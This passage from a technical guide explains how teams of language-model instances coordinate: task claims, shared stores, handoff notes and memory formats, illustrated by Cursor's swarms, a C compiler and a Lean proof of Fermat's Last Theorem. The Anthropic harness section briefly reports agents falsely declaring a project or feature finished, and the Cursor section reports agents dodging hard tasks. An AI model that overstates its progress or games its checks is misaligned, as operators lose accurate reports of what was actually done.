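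The urn example suggests two ways to improve a debate, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both with two small models in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. First, they collected ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most from one another. This makes it more likely that some instance starts with the right answer, but it requires generating five extra answers. Second, they had instances state their confidence from 0 to 10 and trained them to give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often, the average opinion moves toward the truth.

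With Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary debate scored 84.7% on school mathematics, a vote scored 90.8%, and debate with both changes scored 93.2%. Most operators could adopt the varied answers but not the training, and without the training, models tend to sound confident even when they are wrong. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes a simpler change: showing every instance the most common answer from the previous round. This may help small models follow the debate, but Mansuri and colleagues' results suggest that it could also encourage instances to hide their disagreement.

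A vote is usually the better choice on these question-and-answer tests, where every instance has the same information. On the 12 scripts, a vote could go badly wrong. If the Builder and the Checker both guess that dates put the month first, they outvote the Planner, who has read the rule. Instances with different information need to share it before they vote.

### A message format for the three instances

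The Planner, the Builder and the Checker can send each other messages with four labelled lines: the fact, its source, the request and the sender's confidence. The table gives two examples.

| Line | Planner to Builder | Checker to Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Dates stay day first in every script." | "For 4 March, the old script 4 writes 04/03 and the Python version writes 03/04." |
| Source | "Handoff note, session one. The accounts office depends on it." | "I ran both versions on test file 2." |
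| Request | "Convert script 4 to Python and save it. Ask me if a rule seems to be missing." | "Tell the Builder to correct the date order." |
| Confidence | "The team checked this rule on scripts 1–3. I have not opened script 4." | "Certain about test file 2. I have not tried the other files." |

The fact and the request are separate because an instance may need to remember the date rule long after converting script 4. The source lets the reader check a surprising claim and notice when two messages rely on the same line of the note. In the confidence line, the sender states what it has and hasn't checked, which is more useful than a number from a model that hasn't been trained to judge its own accuracy.

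The Planner's message takes about 80 tokens, compared with 40 without the date rule. Over three scripts, the rule adds 120 tokens to the Builder's context, which still leaves more than 2,800 tokens free.

With so few messages, the harness can deliver almost all of them as soon as the reader finishes a call. But it should hold back the Builder's explanation of its code until the Checker has saved its verdict.

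## Sharing a task list and files

Messages are a poor way to decide who does what, because a busy instance reads them late. The Builder may start on script 7 before it sees that the Planner has taken it. A shared store works better, because every instance can check it before starting a task.

### How two instances take the same script

Suppose the operator gives the Planner an editing tool so that it can convert scripts when it has nothing to plan. The team keeps its task list in a text file. An instance without a task opens the file, picks an unclaimed script, writes its name beside it and saves the file. The table compares this arrangement with a store that lets only one instance claim each script.

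| Time | Plain text file | Store with atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The Planner opens the list and sees that script 7 is free. | The same. |
| 10:00:04 | The Builder opens the list and also sees that script 7 is free. | The same. |
| 10:00:09 | The Planner saves the list with "Script 7: Planner". | The Planner requests script 7 on condition that nobody has it. The store records the claim. |
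| 10:00:12 | The Builder saves its own copy of the list with "Script 7: Builder", which erases the Planner's line. | The Builder makes the same request. The condition no longer holds, so the request fails. |
| 10:00:20 | Both instances open script 7. | The Planner opens script 7. The Builder claims script 8. |
| 10:06 | The Planner saves its Python version. | The Planner saves script 7. |
| 10:08 | The Builder saves its version over the Planner's. | The Builder saves script 8. |

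With the text file, the team wastes the 5,350 tokens that one conversion takes. If only the Planner knew the date rule, the team also keeps the wrong version, and neither instance gets an error message. The Builder's save at 10:00:12 also restores the whole list as it stood eight seconds earlier, erasing anything the Checker wrote in between.

An *atomic* write happens completely or not at all, and no other write can come between its test and its change. In a database, the Builder's claim is a single command:

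`UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'Builder' WHERE script = 7 AND owner IS NULL;`

The database returns the number of rows it changed, which is one if the Builder has claimed script 7 and zero if another instance already has it. Files can work the same way, since an operating system can create a file only if no file of that name exists.

The gap between reading and writing is longer for a language model than for an ordinary program, because the model has to produce a reply in between. Suppose the gap is ten seconds and each instance looks for work about every ten minutes, at random times. The chance that another instance reads the list during the gap is about 3% in a team of three and 22% in a team of 16. It is much higher at the start of a project, because all the instances look at once. Copies also tend to make the same choice, which raises the risk further.

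### Dependencies and abandoned claims

The list also has to record the order of the work. Suppose script 9 calls script 7, which calls script 5. A script is ready once nobody holds it and every script it depends on has passed its check. After the claims at 10:00, part of the list looks like this:

| Script | Depends on | Owner | Claim number | Claim expires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None | None | None | Passed |
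| 7 | 5 | Planner | 41 | 10:30 | In progress |
| 8 | None | Builder | 42 | 10:30 | In progress |
| 9 | 7 | None | None | None | Waiting |

Dependencies limit how many instances are useful. If W is the total time the work takes, L is the time for the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and n is the number of instances, then

finishing time ≥ max(W/n, L)

The nine scripts take ten minutes each, so W is 90 minutes. Scripts 5, 7 and 9 form a chain, so L is 30 minutes. Three instances can finish in 30 minutes, and nine can't finish any sooner.

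Claims expire in case their owner crashes. If the session that holds script 7 crashes, the next Planner starts with an empty context, without any record of the claim. The store therefore makes script 7 available to everyone again after 10:30. But the first owner may only have been slow, and may later save its version over its successor's. The claim number prevents this. If the Builder takes over script 7 under number 43, the harness rejects anything submitted under number 41.

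Claude Code has most of these features. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes its shared list, in which each task is pending, in progress or completed. A member that finishes its work can claim the next task that has no unfinished dependencies, and the program locks a file during the claim so that two members can't take the same task. Members sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. A harness can avoid this by marking the task as completed itself when the work passes its check.

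Osmani recommends giving each member five or six tasks and its own set of files, since two members that edit the same file overwrite each other's work. The lead sometimes starts writing code instead of waiting for its team, so Claude Code has a mode that restricts the lead to coordination. Resuming a session restores the lead's conversation but not its team, so the lead may message members that no longer exist.

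### When the instances handle the locks

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, first had its agents manage locks themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a team of equals that shared one coordination file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it, or failed while they held it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help.

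Claiming a single task avoids this queue because the rest of the list stays open to the other instances. It also requires less of the model, which only has to request a task and read the response.

Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the writer last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Having instances claim tasks can prevent two from working on the same one, but it doesn't ensure that any instance takes the difficult tasks. Cursor solved that problem by giving agents separate roles. Planners divided the project into tasks, and each worker completed one task in its own copy of the code.

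These teams often mixed models, but a later Cursor experiment included teams built from one model. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared an older and a newer version of the system on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The table shows the runs in which Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker. A merge conflict occurs when two changes to the same part of a file do not fit together.

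| Measure | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in about two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Hidden tests passed after four hours | None recorded, because Cursor paused the run | 80% |

In the newer system, planners had to ensure that no two parts of the project decided the same design question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. Workers had handled merge conflicts badly, either overwriting the other change or abandoning their own, so a neutral agent now resolved them. When a file grew too large, the harness blocked changes to it until another agent split it up.

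Cursor made all these changes together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered most. Much of the fall in conflicts came from the newer system saving fewer changes. The older system saved about 70 times as many in the same period, with roughly one conflict for each. The newer system may still have had as many as one conflict for every two changes.

### The C compiler

In February 2026, 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 100,000-line compiler took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. An average session cost about $10, read a million tokens and wrote 70,000.

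The team had no lead and no way to send messages. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code and synchronized it with a central copy through Git, a program that records and combines changes to files. To claim a task, an instance put a text file in a folder called `current_tasks`, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two instances claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second instance had to choose another task. After finishing, the instance merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the central copy and deleted its claim. The harness then started a new session, which had to work out the state of the project from the files, including progress notes that earlier sessions had left.

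This method relies on instances giving a task the same name. If one calls it `parse_if_statement` and another `if_parser`, both claims succeed. A list with fixed task numbers would prevent this.

Most instances took the next obvious problem, but Carlini gave five of them special jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, and one made the programs it produced more efficient. Another criticised the design of the compiler, which was written in Rust, from a Rust developer's point of view and restructured the code. The fifth worked on documentation.

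Carlini spent most of the effort on tests. To save time, an instance could run a random 1% or 10% of them. Its sample stayed the same between runs, so it could detect when it had broken something. Together, the samples of different instances covered all the files. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to keep such changes out of the central copy.

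Work went smoothly while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each instance could work on a different one. It stalled when the team tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 instances were no better than one. Claiming tasks could not help because there was effectively only one task.

Carlini divided the task using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the team's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the team's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. The instances could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked alone, and finding those pairs took a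 further search.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of most test suites. It relied on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. New features and bug fixes kept breaking existing features, and Carlini could not fully fix this. Carlini did not test a single instance with the same budget, so the project shows that such a team can work but not that it outperforms one instance.

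Cursor's experience suggests that the check can be too strict. When Cursor required all the code to be correct before any agent could save a change, a single typing error could stop hundreds of agents. Many of them left their own tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests cleaning up a separate branch before release. Carlini's milder rule blocked a change only if it broke something that had worked. This rule seems better for a small team, because each instance is then responsible only for its own change.

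The check should also be a program rather than another instance of the model. Cursor once had an agent that reviewed and merged all the workers' output, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in September

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly than most software. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Instances of an internal Claude model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step.

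The first attempts failed. After some early success, the instances lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Their work supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research group whose platform Anthropic used next, adds that the instances had duplicated work.

That platform, Prove2Me, replaces shared files with a graph of mathematical statements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that when several agents edit the same files, their changes interfere, and the computer must recheck everything that depends on each change. Prove2Me therefore stores each statement apart from its proofs. An agent can prove a statement by assuming simpler ones that nobody has proved yet. Each assumption becomes a new task in the graph, and the platform marks the original statement as proved once all its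 assumptions are proved.

One example is a theorem about cubes in many dimensions, whose proof rests mainly on three smaller results. An agent can prove any of these without opening the main theorem. If two agents choose the same result, they waste effort, but neither can overwrite the other's proof because a statement can have several proofs.

Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so an instance with an empty context can rely on it without checking whether it has changed. To correct an error, an agent posts a new statement. During work on the theorem about cubes, one agent assumed something that another then disproved. The first agent posted a new version that included the missing condition, which completed that part of the proof.

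Agents can also duplicate work by writing the same result in two incompatible forms. To prevent this, the person in charge of a project sets milestones, each with one approved wording. Agents must search the existing statements before adding a new one, and they attach a plain-language description to make the search easier.

With Prove2Me, dozens of instances finished the proof in 11 days. They used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. Other instances usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Instances also learned of progress from the graph, without messages. On the fifth day, three of them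 noticed within 25 seconds of each other that an important theorem had been proved.

Anthropic credits Prove2Me with the turnaround. That explanation fits the earlier failure, since the graph kept exactly the information that the instances had lost. But the successful run also used a new harness, which may explain part of the improvement.

### The repeat in November

Anthropic then tried the proof again without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all instances of an early version of that model. Under the prompt, the lead was to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask when a task was unclear. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

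Each instance had its own Git branch and its own virtual machine, where a classifier checked every command before it ran. Separate machines were necessary because when about 100 instances shared one, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart when it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

The instances used a Postgres database, which can handle simultaneous writes from all of them, to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. When an instance had a proof, it submitted a request to merge its branch into the main one, where a grader checked the proof.

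The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the September team, or about two million per instance, and its proof was a seventh as long. A general-purpose database can therefore replace a specialised platform, at least for this model.

The November team had a head start, though. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. Much of the planning was done before timing began. The November team also used a newer model, so the difference in speed is weak evidence about databases and graphs.

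| | C compiler | Fermat, September | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 140 million | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Source of tasks | Each instance chose its own | Shared graph of statements | Lead's assignments and a database |
| Separation of work | Own copy of the code | One file per statement or proof | Own branch and machine |
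| Outside check | Test suites and GCC | Lean | Lean and a grader |

All three teams kept the state of the project outside any instance's context, where a new session could look it up. They also had a check that did not depend on a model's opinion. An instance could build on work it had never seen, from a session that had ended, because the work had passed that check.

### What an outside check covers

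Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a short, invalid proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Two independent checking programs also accepted Anthropic's proof, so it does not depend on Lean alone. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof is complete.

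More often, the check is sound but tests the wrong thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the September proof with the papers it follows. The final theorem is the right one, but some intermediate results cover narrower cases than the published ones or use different definitions. These differences don't affect the final theorem, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results.

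Prove2Me deals with this by having people check only the goal, its definitions and the milestones. A separate agent, which is given only the Lean code, translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. Agents can then add thousands of intermediate statements that nobody reads, because a false one can't make Lean accept a false goal.

Many jobs have no such check. If a team writes a policy report, a shared list can still stop two instances from drafting the same chapter, and branches can keep their drafts apart. But "completed" then means only that an instance marked the chapter that way. If the chapter is wrong, others will build on it, and adding instances produces more text based on the error. Anthropic's fantasy game teams had a shared repository and a forum, and still produced games that people could hardly play. An automatic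 test for whether a game is easy to learn is much harder to write than one for whether a compiler works.

None of the three projects is evidence that a large team can do unchecked work well. An operator should first look for parts of such work that a program can test, such as whether each quotation in the report appears in its source. A person has to judge the rest, so the team should produce no more than that person can read.

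The situation is better for the 12 scripts because the old scripts can serve the same purpose as GCC. The harness can mark script 7 as passed only if its output matches the old script's output on a machine with the accounts office's date settings. A person should confirm those settings and the list of common rules before any instance claims a script.

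## Writing notes for later sessions

A new session can learn from the shared list that the Planner claimed script 7 and never finished it. The list does not show which methods the Planner tried, why it abandoned one of them, or which fault remains. That information was in a context that no longer exists, so a new Planner has it only if the old one wrote a handoff note.

### Anthropic's harness for long tasks

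Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes the main documented method for working from such notes. Anthropic compares an agent's sessions to shifts on a software project where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran over many sessions with only a short request, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, it did not produce an application good enough to release, even with compaction.

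The model tended to attempt the whole application at once. It ran out of context partway through a feature, so the next instance had to guess what the half-written code was for and spend a long time getting the application to run again. Later in a project, an instance would see how much already worked and declare the job finished. The table lists these failures and two others, with Anthropic's remedies.

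| Failure | What the first session prepares | What every later session does |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the whole project finished too early | A list of all the features, each marked as failing | Reads the list and picks one unfinished feature |
| Leaving bugs or unexplained work behind | A Git repository and a progress file | Reads both and runs a basic test at the start, then saves its code and updates the progress file at the end |
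| Marking a feature as complete too early | The same list of features | Tests the feature carefully before changing its mark |
| Losing time on how to run the application | A short program that starts it | Reads that program first |

Anthropic calls the first session an "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but they differ only in their first user prompt. The system prompt, tools and harness are the same. This setup is close to the teams discussed here, since instances of one model have different prompts and pass on what they know through notes. However, only one instance runs at a time, so they can't ask each other questions.

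For the copy of the chat website, the list contained more than 200 features. Each had a description, steps for testing it and a field called `passes`, which started as false. Anthropic instructed later instances to change only that field and told them that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than one of ordinary formatted text. An operator can also have the harness reject any change outside the `passes` field.

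The list is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Without explicit instructions, Claude often ran small tests of its code and did not notice when a feature failed for a user. Results improved greatly when Anthropic gave it a tool for clicking through the application in a browser. But the tool did not show the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

Anthropic supports the method with descriptions of what went wrong and what helped. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gives no completion rates, bug rates or costs, and no measured comparison with a simpler method. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) reviewed 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications and found almost no proper measurements. The exception was a test of one model in eight harnesses, where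 the success rate ranged from 68% to 88%. The test had only 25 tasks, so the best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks, and it did not isolate the effect of notes.

The method also dates from a weaker generation of models. Anthropic later argued that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. With Claude Opus 4.6, its engineers no longer had to divide the work into fixed stages. They first cut the harness back radically, but then couldn't easily tell which parts mattered, so they removed one part at a time and compared the results. An operator could test a note-taking routine in the same way. But some parts of the routine supply information that even a better model would lack. A more capable Planner still can't know what the accounts office wants unless someone has written it down.

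### Ending a session

An instance should write notes as it works, because a session may stop without warning. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature that lets Claude keep files between sessions. When a programmer turns it on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the prompt that tells Claude to check its saved files before doing anything else and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment.

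Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the same habit in agents that work indefinitely. Such an agent sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it completes its task, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. A database holds the events, because a crash could lose an event sent straight to the agent. Unfinished tasks for the 12 scripts should likewise stay in the shared list, even if a note also mentions them.

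For the 12 scripts, an instance that is about to stop can follow these steps:

1. Save the code in Git in a state that runs, or restore the last version that did.
2. Ask the Checker to test it, and let the harness record the result in the shared list.
3. For each unfinished script, write down its state, the decisions and their reasons, the methods that failed, the next step and where to find the evidence.
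4. Copy any rule that other scripts need into the common rules, and mark it as unconfirmed until the operator approves it.
5. Delete anything that the code or the list already shows.

Recording the reason for a decision lets a later instance judge whether the decision still applies. If the accounts office replaces its software, a rule that exists only because of the old software can be dropped, but an instance that sees only the rule won't know that.

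Recording failed attempts matters more for copies of one model than for people, because a new instance of the same model is quite likely to start with the idea that has already failed, while a new engineer might happen to start with a different one.

If the notes state the next step, the new session doesn't have to work out its own task. In trials for their experiment with forgetful teams, Jones and Hauert found that instances prompted without a clear directive often checked their inbox and the shared store, found both empty, and concluded that they had nothing to do.

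The state of a script is easier to record if the team has agreed beforehand what "finished" means. In Anthropic's team of a planner, a generator and an evaluator, the generator and the evaluator wrote such an agreement before each stage. The agreement for the stage that included a game's level editor contained 27 criteria. If the agreement is in a file, a new Checker can apply the same criteria as the previous one.

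### Where the notes go

The operator's rules and the instances' own notes should be in separate files. AAIF warns that if they are mixed, something an agent only inferred can be treated as an approved instruction. In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in one file, and Claude writes its own notes in a separate folder. According to Anthropic, those notes cover the user's preferences, corrections, current decisions and deadlines, and places to look for outside information. Claude leaves out anything it can derive from the code, such as the location of a file.

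Every instance in a team also has to receive the notes. In Claude Code, a helper does not usually get the notes of the instance that started it. In the first example, the Builder missed the date rule for the same reason. The harness can prevent this by putting the common rules in all three prompts and giving each instance the entry for its own script.

AAIF also distinguishes information needed to resume a task from information that should influence later work. For example, the list of failing tests for script 7 is useless once the script passes, but the accounts office's required format for amounts will still matter for script 12. Keeping the two kinds in separate places makes it easy to delete the first without losing the second.

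### Starting a session

In Anthropic's harness, each new session first confirms which folder it is in, because it may edit only the files there. It then reads the progress file and the Git history, and chooses the most important unfinished feature from the list. Before writing any code, it starts the application and tests a basic function. For the chat website, it opened a new chat, sent a message and checked that a reply arrived. If an earlier session had left the application broken, adding another feature would probably have made things worse.

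The same order works for the 12 scripts:

1. Read the common rules and the handoff note.
2. Read the shared list and the latest changes in Git, and look for anything that contradicts the note.
3. Ask the Checker to test one finished script again.
4. Claim one script and read its entry.
5. Open only the files that the entry names.

This uses tokens in every session, and Anthropic doesn't report how many, but the session doesn't have to rediscover how to run its tests. In this project the last step saves more, because a new instance that opens finished scripts to learn the state of the project can use up most of its context before it starts work.

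### Dividing 20,000 tokens

Anthropic advises programmers to look for the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. A fixed token limit for each kind of text helps, because notes and messages can otherwise gradually take up the space needed for the work.

| Part of the context | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 1,000 | The instance's job, the tool descriptions and the operator's rules |
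| Notes | 2,000 | Common rules learned so far, the state of the project and the entry for the current script |
| Messages | 3,000 | Requests, answers and verdicts from the other instances |
| Work | 14,000 | Old scripts, Python versions, test reports and the new handoff note |

The handoff note appears in two of these rows because the instance reads one note and writes the next, and both take up space. Converting a script takes 5,350 tokens, not counting messages. After two scripts, the role prompt, the notes and the work add up to 13,700 tokens. A third script would bring the total to 19,050 and leave 950 for all the messages and the new note, which may be 2,000 tokens long.

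An instance that reads and writes full notes should therefore stop after two scripts. The Builder in the first example had room for three only because it did neither. Editing a few lines of the old note instead of rewriting it would save space, but a third script would still leave little room for correcting a mistake.

The harness should count the tokens and signal when to stop, because an instance can only estimate the total and may wrap up too early.

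### A poor note and a good one

Suppose the Planner has to stop work on script 7 before the script passes its tests. A poor handoff note might read: "Good progress on script 7. Dates are fixed and amounts mostly work now, though they were tricky. Nearly all tests pass. It just needs a final check, then move on."

Even if every sentence is true, the next Planner would still have to find out which test fails and what format the amounts need. It might well repeat the method that made the amounts tricky, or run a quick test and mark the script as finished.

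A good note has a line for each thing the next session needs:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Heading | "Script 7. Planner, end of session 3, claim 41." |
| State | "Converted but not passed. The Checker's second run matched on 11 of 12 test files." |
| Decision | "Amounts use a decimal comma, because the accounts office's import program rejects a decimal point." |
| Failed attempt | "I took the comma from the machine's regional settings. That worked on the test machine and failed with the accounts office's settings." |
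| Next step | "In test file 9, negative amounts lose their minus sign. Correct `format_amount`, then ask the Checker to run all 12 files." |
| Evidence | "Checker's report: `reports/script7-run2.txt`. Rules of the import program: `docs/import.txt`. Code: latest Git commit." |

This note takes about 170 tokens, some 130 more than the poor one. With it, the next Planner can open the Python version (2,800 tokens) and go straight to the fault. With the poor note, it would probably also open the old script (2,500 tokens) to see how amounts should look, and it might still not find out about the import program, which the old script may not mention.

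When script 7 passes, its entry can be cut to one line, such as "Script 7: passed, session 4, details in `notes/script7.txt`", and the rule about decimal commas can move to the common rules. If each finished script takes 30 tokens, nine of them take 270. With 500 tokens for the common rules and 250 for each of the three remaining scripts, the total is 1,520, which is within the 2,000-token limit.

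### Forms of memory

The plan above combines a short index with longer files. Other forms are simpler, and each suits some kinds of information.

| Form | What a new session reads | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One growing file | All of it, or as much as the harness loads | Easy to write, and nobody has to choose what to drop | Old and current statements accumulate side by side |
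| A rewritten summary | One short text | Stays the same size | Anything the writer omits disappears from the summary |
| Dated entries | Usually the latest one or two | Shows which statement is newer | An early rule disappears from view unless someone copies it forward |
| A searchable archive | The results of a search | Can hold far more than any context | The instance has to realise that it should search |
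| An index pointing to originals | One line per subject, then the files it chooses | Short, and keeps the evidence | A badly worded line can hide a useful file |

A single growing file is a good start for a small project. Harnesses differ in how they handle a file that outgrows its limit. Claude Code keeps an index of Claude's own notes and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. If instances add new entries at the bottom, later sessions miss the newest ones first. Claude Code checks the index's length each time Claude writes to it and, if it is too long, returns an error message with an instruction to shorten it.

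A rewritten summary avoids this growth, but a mistake in the summary can remain after the material that would have exposed it has left the context. Anthropic recommends using summaries together with saved files for long tasks. The summaries keep the context small, and the files preserve whatever must not depend on a summary.

Dates help an instance choose between two conflicting statements, and Claude Code records when Claude last changed each of its notes. But a date alone should not decide the choice. According to AAIF, a recent speculative note should not override an older decision that people approved. The common rules should therefore require notes to carry a mark for approval as well as a date.

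An archive can keep everything, which suits a project with thousands of notes. Many archives search by meaning, so they may return a passage about the right subject that lacks the exact fact. File names and error codes are easier to find with an ordinary word search. Date and status labels can help prevent a search from returning an outdated document instead of the current one.

Instances may also fail to look up stored text. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of managing context, using four models and two sets of programming tasks. In some settings, the harness removed old text from the context but let the model retrieve it. The models rarely did so, and the option did not make them more accurate. The most efficient method first removed text by fixed rules and only then asked the model for a summary.

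Wang studied single coding agents that removed text from their own contexts. Most of the benefit came from preventing the context from overflowing, and it grew as the limit became tighter. This result may not hold for notes between sessions, where a new session starts with nothing and has more reason to look things up. Even so, the harness should load the notes that every session needs and leave only the details for the instance to find.

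An index suits the 12 scripts best, since each has its own file and an instance rarely needs more than two of them. But the common rules should be in the index in full, because an instance has no reason to open a file about the date rule if its context doesn't mention that rule.

### Three instances and a decaying store

Jones and Hauert's experiment shows which of these forms forgetful instances use when they get no instructions on how to keep notes. The experiment ran ten teams of three for 100 cycles each. Five teams combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five had two instances of Kimi and one of Gemini. Unlike a team of differently prompted copies, these teams mixed models, and every instance got the same prompt.

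Each instance could write up to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) per cycle, counting messages and stored text. Jones and Hauert allowed 20,000 in their first trials but lowered the limit because Claude wrote so much more than the other models.

At the end of each cycle, the harness replaced some of the letters and digits in stored text and messages. The probability of damage followed an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at ten cycles and a slope of 0.5. For text that is *a* cycles old, this gives

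p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

The probability is about 3% after three cycles, 50% after ten and 95% after about 16, when the harness deleted the text. Spaces, punctuation and entry names stayed intact. An instance could preserve information by writing it out again, which reset its age to zero. Adding new text to an old entry did not protect the existing text.

The teams settled into three strategies, which Jones and Hauert label accumulators, writers and explorers. Accumulators kept something like one growing file. Writers made dated entries, often from a template with parts such as an overview, a reflection and a status. Explorers gave their entries long descriptive names and used the list of names as a kind of index.

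| | Accumulators | Writers | Explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Different entry names used | 300–480 | 476–995 | 824 and 1,690 |
| Damaged share of the stored text they read | 38–52% | 5–18% | 20% and 41% |
| Share of stored text never read again | 2–9% | 5–31% | 36% and 43% |

Accumulators wasted little of what they wrote because they kept reopening the same few entries, but they also kept rereading the oldest and most damaged parts. Writers usually read what the team had written one cycle earlier, while it was still nearly intact. Explorers often never reopened an entry, though its name could still be useful. Names made up more than a third of all the text they read.

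Each of the ten teams named at least some entries by cycle, for example `cycle_47_summary`. These entries held between 40% and 98% of a team's stored text. The habit probably came from the prompt, which gave the current cycle number. In cycle 48, an instance with no memory could work out the likely name of the previous summary.

Predictable names were useful because the stores grew much faster than anyone read them. The stores reached about 100 entries in the teams without Claude and over 150 in the teams with it, but a whole team opened only about eight different entries per cycle.

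No text could survive more than 16 cycles, but some themes lasted far longer. Jones and Hauert looked for unusual terms that a team used at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Invented names lasted longest, a few of them for almost the whole run. Common terms included "Void Garden" and "Sentient Archive". Newly coined words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles.

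Jones and Hauert also measured whether whole passages returned to earlier subjects. Each team had written between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel. Jones and Hauert cut each team's text into pieces of 1,000 characters, turned each piece into a vector representing its meaning, and compared the sequence with 100 shuffled versions. In all ten teams, the real text had more structured repetition at distances of over 15 cycles than the shuffled versions. But the teams' writing repeated much longer sequences of subjects than human books did.

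A project needs its notes to preserve facts, which is harder than preserving a theme. "Sentient Archive" can remain a theme even if its description changes with every retelling, but the date rule is useless if "day first" ever becomes "month first". The experiment set no task with a right answer, so it did not test whether notes preserve facts.

Jones and Hauert didn't test any teams with a non-decaying store, so they can't say whether the decay caused the strategies. Ten teams are also too few to show which models tend to use which strategy.

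The writers' approach still looks the most useful for instances with little context. Writers read about 9,200 to 12,600 characters per turn, compared with 14,300 to 18,400 for accumulators. Ordinary files don't decay, so a real team would benefit mainly from having less to read. For the 12 scripts, the harness can put the session number in every prompt and require names such as `session_3_script_7`, which the next session can open without searching. The common rules should have a fixed name instead, because a session that read only the latest entry would miss the date rule, which was set in session one.

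## Errors caused by lost or distorted memory

A session that opens the right note can still go wrong, because the note may be old, incomplete or false. *HaluMem*, a benchmark for agents' memory systems, tests for errors when a system stores information, updates it, and uses it to answer a question. An operator can find where an error occurred by comparing the original log, each version of the note, and the prompt the later instance received. If the date rule is in the log but not in the note, the writer dropped it. If it is in the note but not in the prompt, the harness failed to load it. If it is in the prompt and the Builder still writes the month first, the Builder misread or ignored it.

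The table lists seven errors and the signs of each that an operator might find in the logs of the 12 scripts.

| Error | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Repeated work | Two sessions make nearly the same change to script 7, and the second never opened the shared list |
| Stale fact | The note describes an older Git commit than the one the instance is working on |
| Detail lost in a summary | A rule appears in an early note but not in the latest one, and nobody cancelled it |
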